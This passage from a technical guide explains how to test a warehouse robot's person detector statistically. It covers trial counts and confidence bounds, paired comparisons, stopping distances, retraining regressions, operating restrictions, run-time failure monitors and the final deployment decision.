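Reports can define the bound differently. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which corresponds to a miss rate of up to 16.8% instead of 13.9%. The paper uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

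The robot's true miss rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. If the team allows one miss, it needs 473 trials to show a rate below 1%. The team should set the number of trials and allowed misses before testing, because starting again after every miss gives a robot that exceeds the limit many chances to pass.

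Video frames don't count as independent trials, because neighbouring frames show the same person in the same light. Suppose the team records ten approaches, each ten seconds long at 30 frames per second, and the detector never misses the person. Treating the 3,000 frames as independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate, whereas counting only the ten approaches, if they are independent, gives 26%. *CORE-RL* (2026) states the same requirement for robot control software, where the exact bound holds only if each run starts from a fresh, independently drawn state.

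Separate approaches can also be too similar. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, 299 approaches to one mannequin in one vest show only how well the detector copes with that vest, and a claim about all the vests on the site requires testing many of them.

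### Comparing the same scene with and without a change

To find out whether a reflective vest causes misses, the team can test each scene twice, once with a dark coat and once with the vest. Suppose it does this in 60 scenes:

| | Found with the vest | Missed with the vest |
|---|---|---|
| **Found with the coat** | 45 | 8 |
| **Missed with the coat** | 1 | 6 |

Recall is 88% with the coat and 77% with the vest. In 51 scenes, the clothing made no difference. The evidence comes from the other nine, where the classifier failed only with the vest in eight and only with the coat in one. If clothing had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Ignoring the pairs and comparing 53 of 60 with 46 of 60 would give about 9%. Pairing helps because it removes the effect of differences between scenes, such as distance and background.

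The two runs in each pair should be close together in time. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe robot arms that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After the lab was reorganised, the same software failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. The researchers recommend alternating the versions within one session, without telling the person judging the results which version is running.

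A difference that could be due to chance doesn't show that the vest is harmless. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) addresses this by accepting a method that uses fewer resources only if the evidence rules out a loss of more than five percentage points. If the robot never loses a person when the vest replaces the coat, the team needs 59 pairs to show that such losses occur in less than 5% of scenes.

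Testing many conditions produces false alarms. If none of 20 conditions has any effect and the team tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear harmful. The result from the worst condition is misleading for the same reason. If true recall is 95% in all 20 conditions, with 20 trials in each, there is a 79% chance that at least one will show recall of 85% or lower.

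The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here, so the vest result, at 4%, would no longer count. But with this correction testers also miss real weaknesses, which is usually the more serious mistake in a safety test. It is better to run new trials after each suspicious result and judge the condition on those trials alone.

### One missed frame or a whole missed approach

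A robot can miss a person in several frames and still stop in time. What matters is whether it confirms the person before it reaches the distance at which it has to brake. For speed $v$, delay $t$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, starts braking 0.25 seconds after its tracker confirms a person, and slows at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.375 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs 1.5 metres to stop. To leave half a metre of clearance, it must confirm the person from at least 2 metres away.

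If the detector can first recognise a standing person at 5 metres, the robot has 3 metres, or two seconds, in which to do so. At ten frames per second, that is 20 frames. Suppose the tracker needs three detections in a row. A detector with 90% recall per frame can then lead to very different results:

- If the misses are random and independent, the robot misses about one approach in 100,000.
- If glare hides the person throughout one approach in ten and the detector works perfectly in the others, the robot misses 10% of approaches.

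The team should therefore count an approach as missed if the tracker hasn't confirmed the person by 2 metres, and use approaches to calculate the bounds above. Recall per frame is still useful for finding the cause of a miss. At the 40% recall for safety clothing, the robot would miss 44% of approaches even if the misses in individual frames were random.

The robot has far less time to react if the person is walking towards it. It takes 1.75 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 2.5 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to confirm the person when they are almost 4.5 metres away, less than 0.2 seconds after they come into range. That is too short for three detections, so this robot needs a longer detection range, a lower speed or harder braking, however accurate its classifier is.

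### Retraining and testing everything again

If the detector misses people who are clearly visible in the images, the obvious remedy is to add images of the kind its training data lacks, after correcting the camera's exposure if that is at fault. Majumdar and colleagues added data from three difficult conditions, which improved their robot arm's success in those conditions and also raised it two- to fivefold in some conditions for which they had added no data. However, they measured how well the arm completed a task, not how many people a detector finds. Other gains have been smaller, such as the six points that Baek and colleagues gained by training on pictures from their rig.

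Retraining can also make a classifier fail on images it used to get right. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that learned additional classes. In one update, the error rate on the original classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the test images from those classes went from right to wrong. In another update, their training method reduced that share from 9.2% to about 6%. These percentages may not carry over to retraining on pictures of workwear, which doesn't add a class, but the risk does, because training adjusts the same network weights the classifier uses to recognise everyone else.

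After retraining the detector, the team should test every condition again, including those the robot had passed. An easy first step is to run the old and new detectors on the stored images and list each person whom only the old one found. Those images must not be in the new training data, and the final trials need scenes that the team hasn't used before.

Retraining doesn't protect people in conditions for which nobody collected images, and it can't recover detail that the sensor never recorded. Training on dim scenes helped Zhai and colleagues' robot arm at 40 lux, but not at 20.

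### Restricting where and when the robot works

The team can avoid running the robot in conditions that depend on place or time, such as low sun at the west dock. It can't easily exclude clothing, because a worker in full workwear may walk into any aisle, but it can sometimes remove the condition that makes the clothing a problem. For example, if reflective strips cause misses only when the robot's own lamp is on, and the aisles are bright enough without it, the team can switch the lamp off and test again.

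If the team tests many conditions and approves the robot for only those that pass, some may pass by luck. Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 1% in 20 conditions, so none of them meets a requirement of less than 1%. Each still has about a 5% chance of producing 299 trials without a miss, and the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the team needs 597 trials without a miss in each condition. This problem doesn't arise if the team deploys the robot only when all 20 conditions pass.

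A restriction doesn't protect people if it doesn't match the danger. A no-go zone timed for low sun doesn't cover a forklift's headlamp at noon, and someone may still drive the robot through the zone by hand.

### Slowing the robot

Suppose low sun cuts the distance at which the detector recognises a standing person from 5 metres to 2.5. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot has only half a metre, or about three frames, to confirm the person, so all three detections have to succeed. Halving the speed reduces the stopping distance to 0.47 metres. With the same clearance, the robot again has about two seconds, or 20 frames, to confirm the person. If it does hit someone, it has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

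Slowing the robot down gives its detector more attempts to spot a person, but it doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same reason. Slowing down also protects someone who stands still better than someone who walks towards the robot or steps out from behind a shelf. The robot needs a signal to slow down, either from a map and a clock or from software that detects the danger.

### Adding a run-time monitor

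A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the robot's software is likely to be failing. It may assess the quality of the camera image, as the degradation detection in cars does, or try to predict errors directly.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict whether a common object detector had missed a person in an image. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and rejects images that look unsafe. They set it to reject 5% of the ordinary images in which the detector had found everyone. This table shows the detector's recall on the images that remained:

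| Test images | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of bad weather and five kinds of artwork and craft | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On everyday photographs, this is a real improvement. Three standard out-of-distribution methods raised recall there only to about 65%, which supports predicting misses instead of unfamiliarity. But in bad weather, the detector still missed 29% of the people in images the monitor had accepted. The tests also don't isolate the effect of lighting. False alarms would need handling too, because a 5% rate at ten frames per second means one every two seconds on average.

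*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors whether a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model will fail its task. A small network computes a risk score from the model's internal state at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes during the task. An earlier method, SAFE, learns the scores and sets the threshold from runs in ordinary conditions. SAFECAST adds runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions.

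The table compares them on two measures. F1 combines the share of failures that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The "area" shows how well the monitor separates failed runs from successful ones across nine threshold settings. The area appears to cover only part of the usual curve, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the monitor is worse than guessing.

| Control model | F1: constant alarm | F1: SAFE | F1: SAFECAST | Area: SAFE | Area: SAFECAST |
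|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE throughout. But with π0 on the real arm, more than half of the runs failed, so an alarm that flagged every run would have a higher F1 than either. Such an alarm is useless, which is why the second measure matters. The largest gain in area, for OpenVLA, wasn't statistically significant after the paper's Bonferroni correction for 12 tests.

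These numbers don't show how well SAFECAST detects failures caused by lighting. The trials on the real arm mixed changes in light with clutter, new objects and different starting positions. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues built monitors from runs in warm dim, cool bright and nearly dark scenes, but tested them on a general mixture of changes. Adding lighting runs alone didn't consistently beat the original combination of extra objects and reworded instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor may do worse in conditions unlike those it learned from.

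*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a much higher figure for another monitor, Sentinel, which detected over 97% of unknown failures. Sentinel checks whether the robot's planned movements stay consistent and uses a vision-language model to assess the robot's progress. The two results come from different robots, tasks and measures, so they don't show that Sentinel is better.

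Neither of these task monitors would necessarily protect a person whom the robot fails to see. A robot can deliver its pallet after passing a worker far too closely. Any monitor must also raise the alarm early enough for the robot to react, and the robot must have a safe action to take. NHTSA found Tesla crashes in which the warning came just before the impact.

### Making the decision

The team should write down its limit before it sees the results. Suppose it requires a miss rate below 1% of approaches in every condition, at a 95% upper bound, and gets these results:

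| Condition | Missed approaches | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, ceiling lamps | 0 of 299 | Just under 1% | Passes |
| Dark coat, night lighting | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | No night work until there are more trials |
| White clothing, low sun | 9 of 60 | 25% | Keep the robot out of the dock in low sun |
| Full workwear, robot's lamp on | 12 of 20 | 78% | Switch off the lamp or retrain, then test again |
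| Vest, wet floor, low sun | Not tested | Unknown | Treat as a failure |

The workwear result means the robot isn't ready to work around people yet, since the team can't keep these workers out of the aisles. If the robot passes with its lamp off and in the remaining conditions, daytime work away from the low sun may become reasonable.

Passing the test may not be enough to justify deployment. If the robot approaches 200 people a day, a 1% miss rate means it fails to detect two of them every day. Most of these misses may be harmless because people step aside, but a safety case shouldn't depend on that. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a miss, or 10,000 hours at two minutes per trial.

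For that reason, the classifier shouldn't be the only thing that stops the robot. A separate safety sensor, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes for any object in the robot's path, can protect people the classifier misses, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions. The team has to test that too, especially near glass and mirrors.

The approval applies to the detector version, camera, speed and site conditions that the team tested. If the site buys new vests, the team should test them under every kind of light in which people will wear them. If the camera or detector changes, the team should repeat every test on the list.
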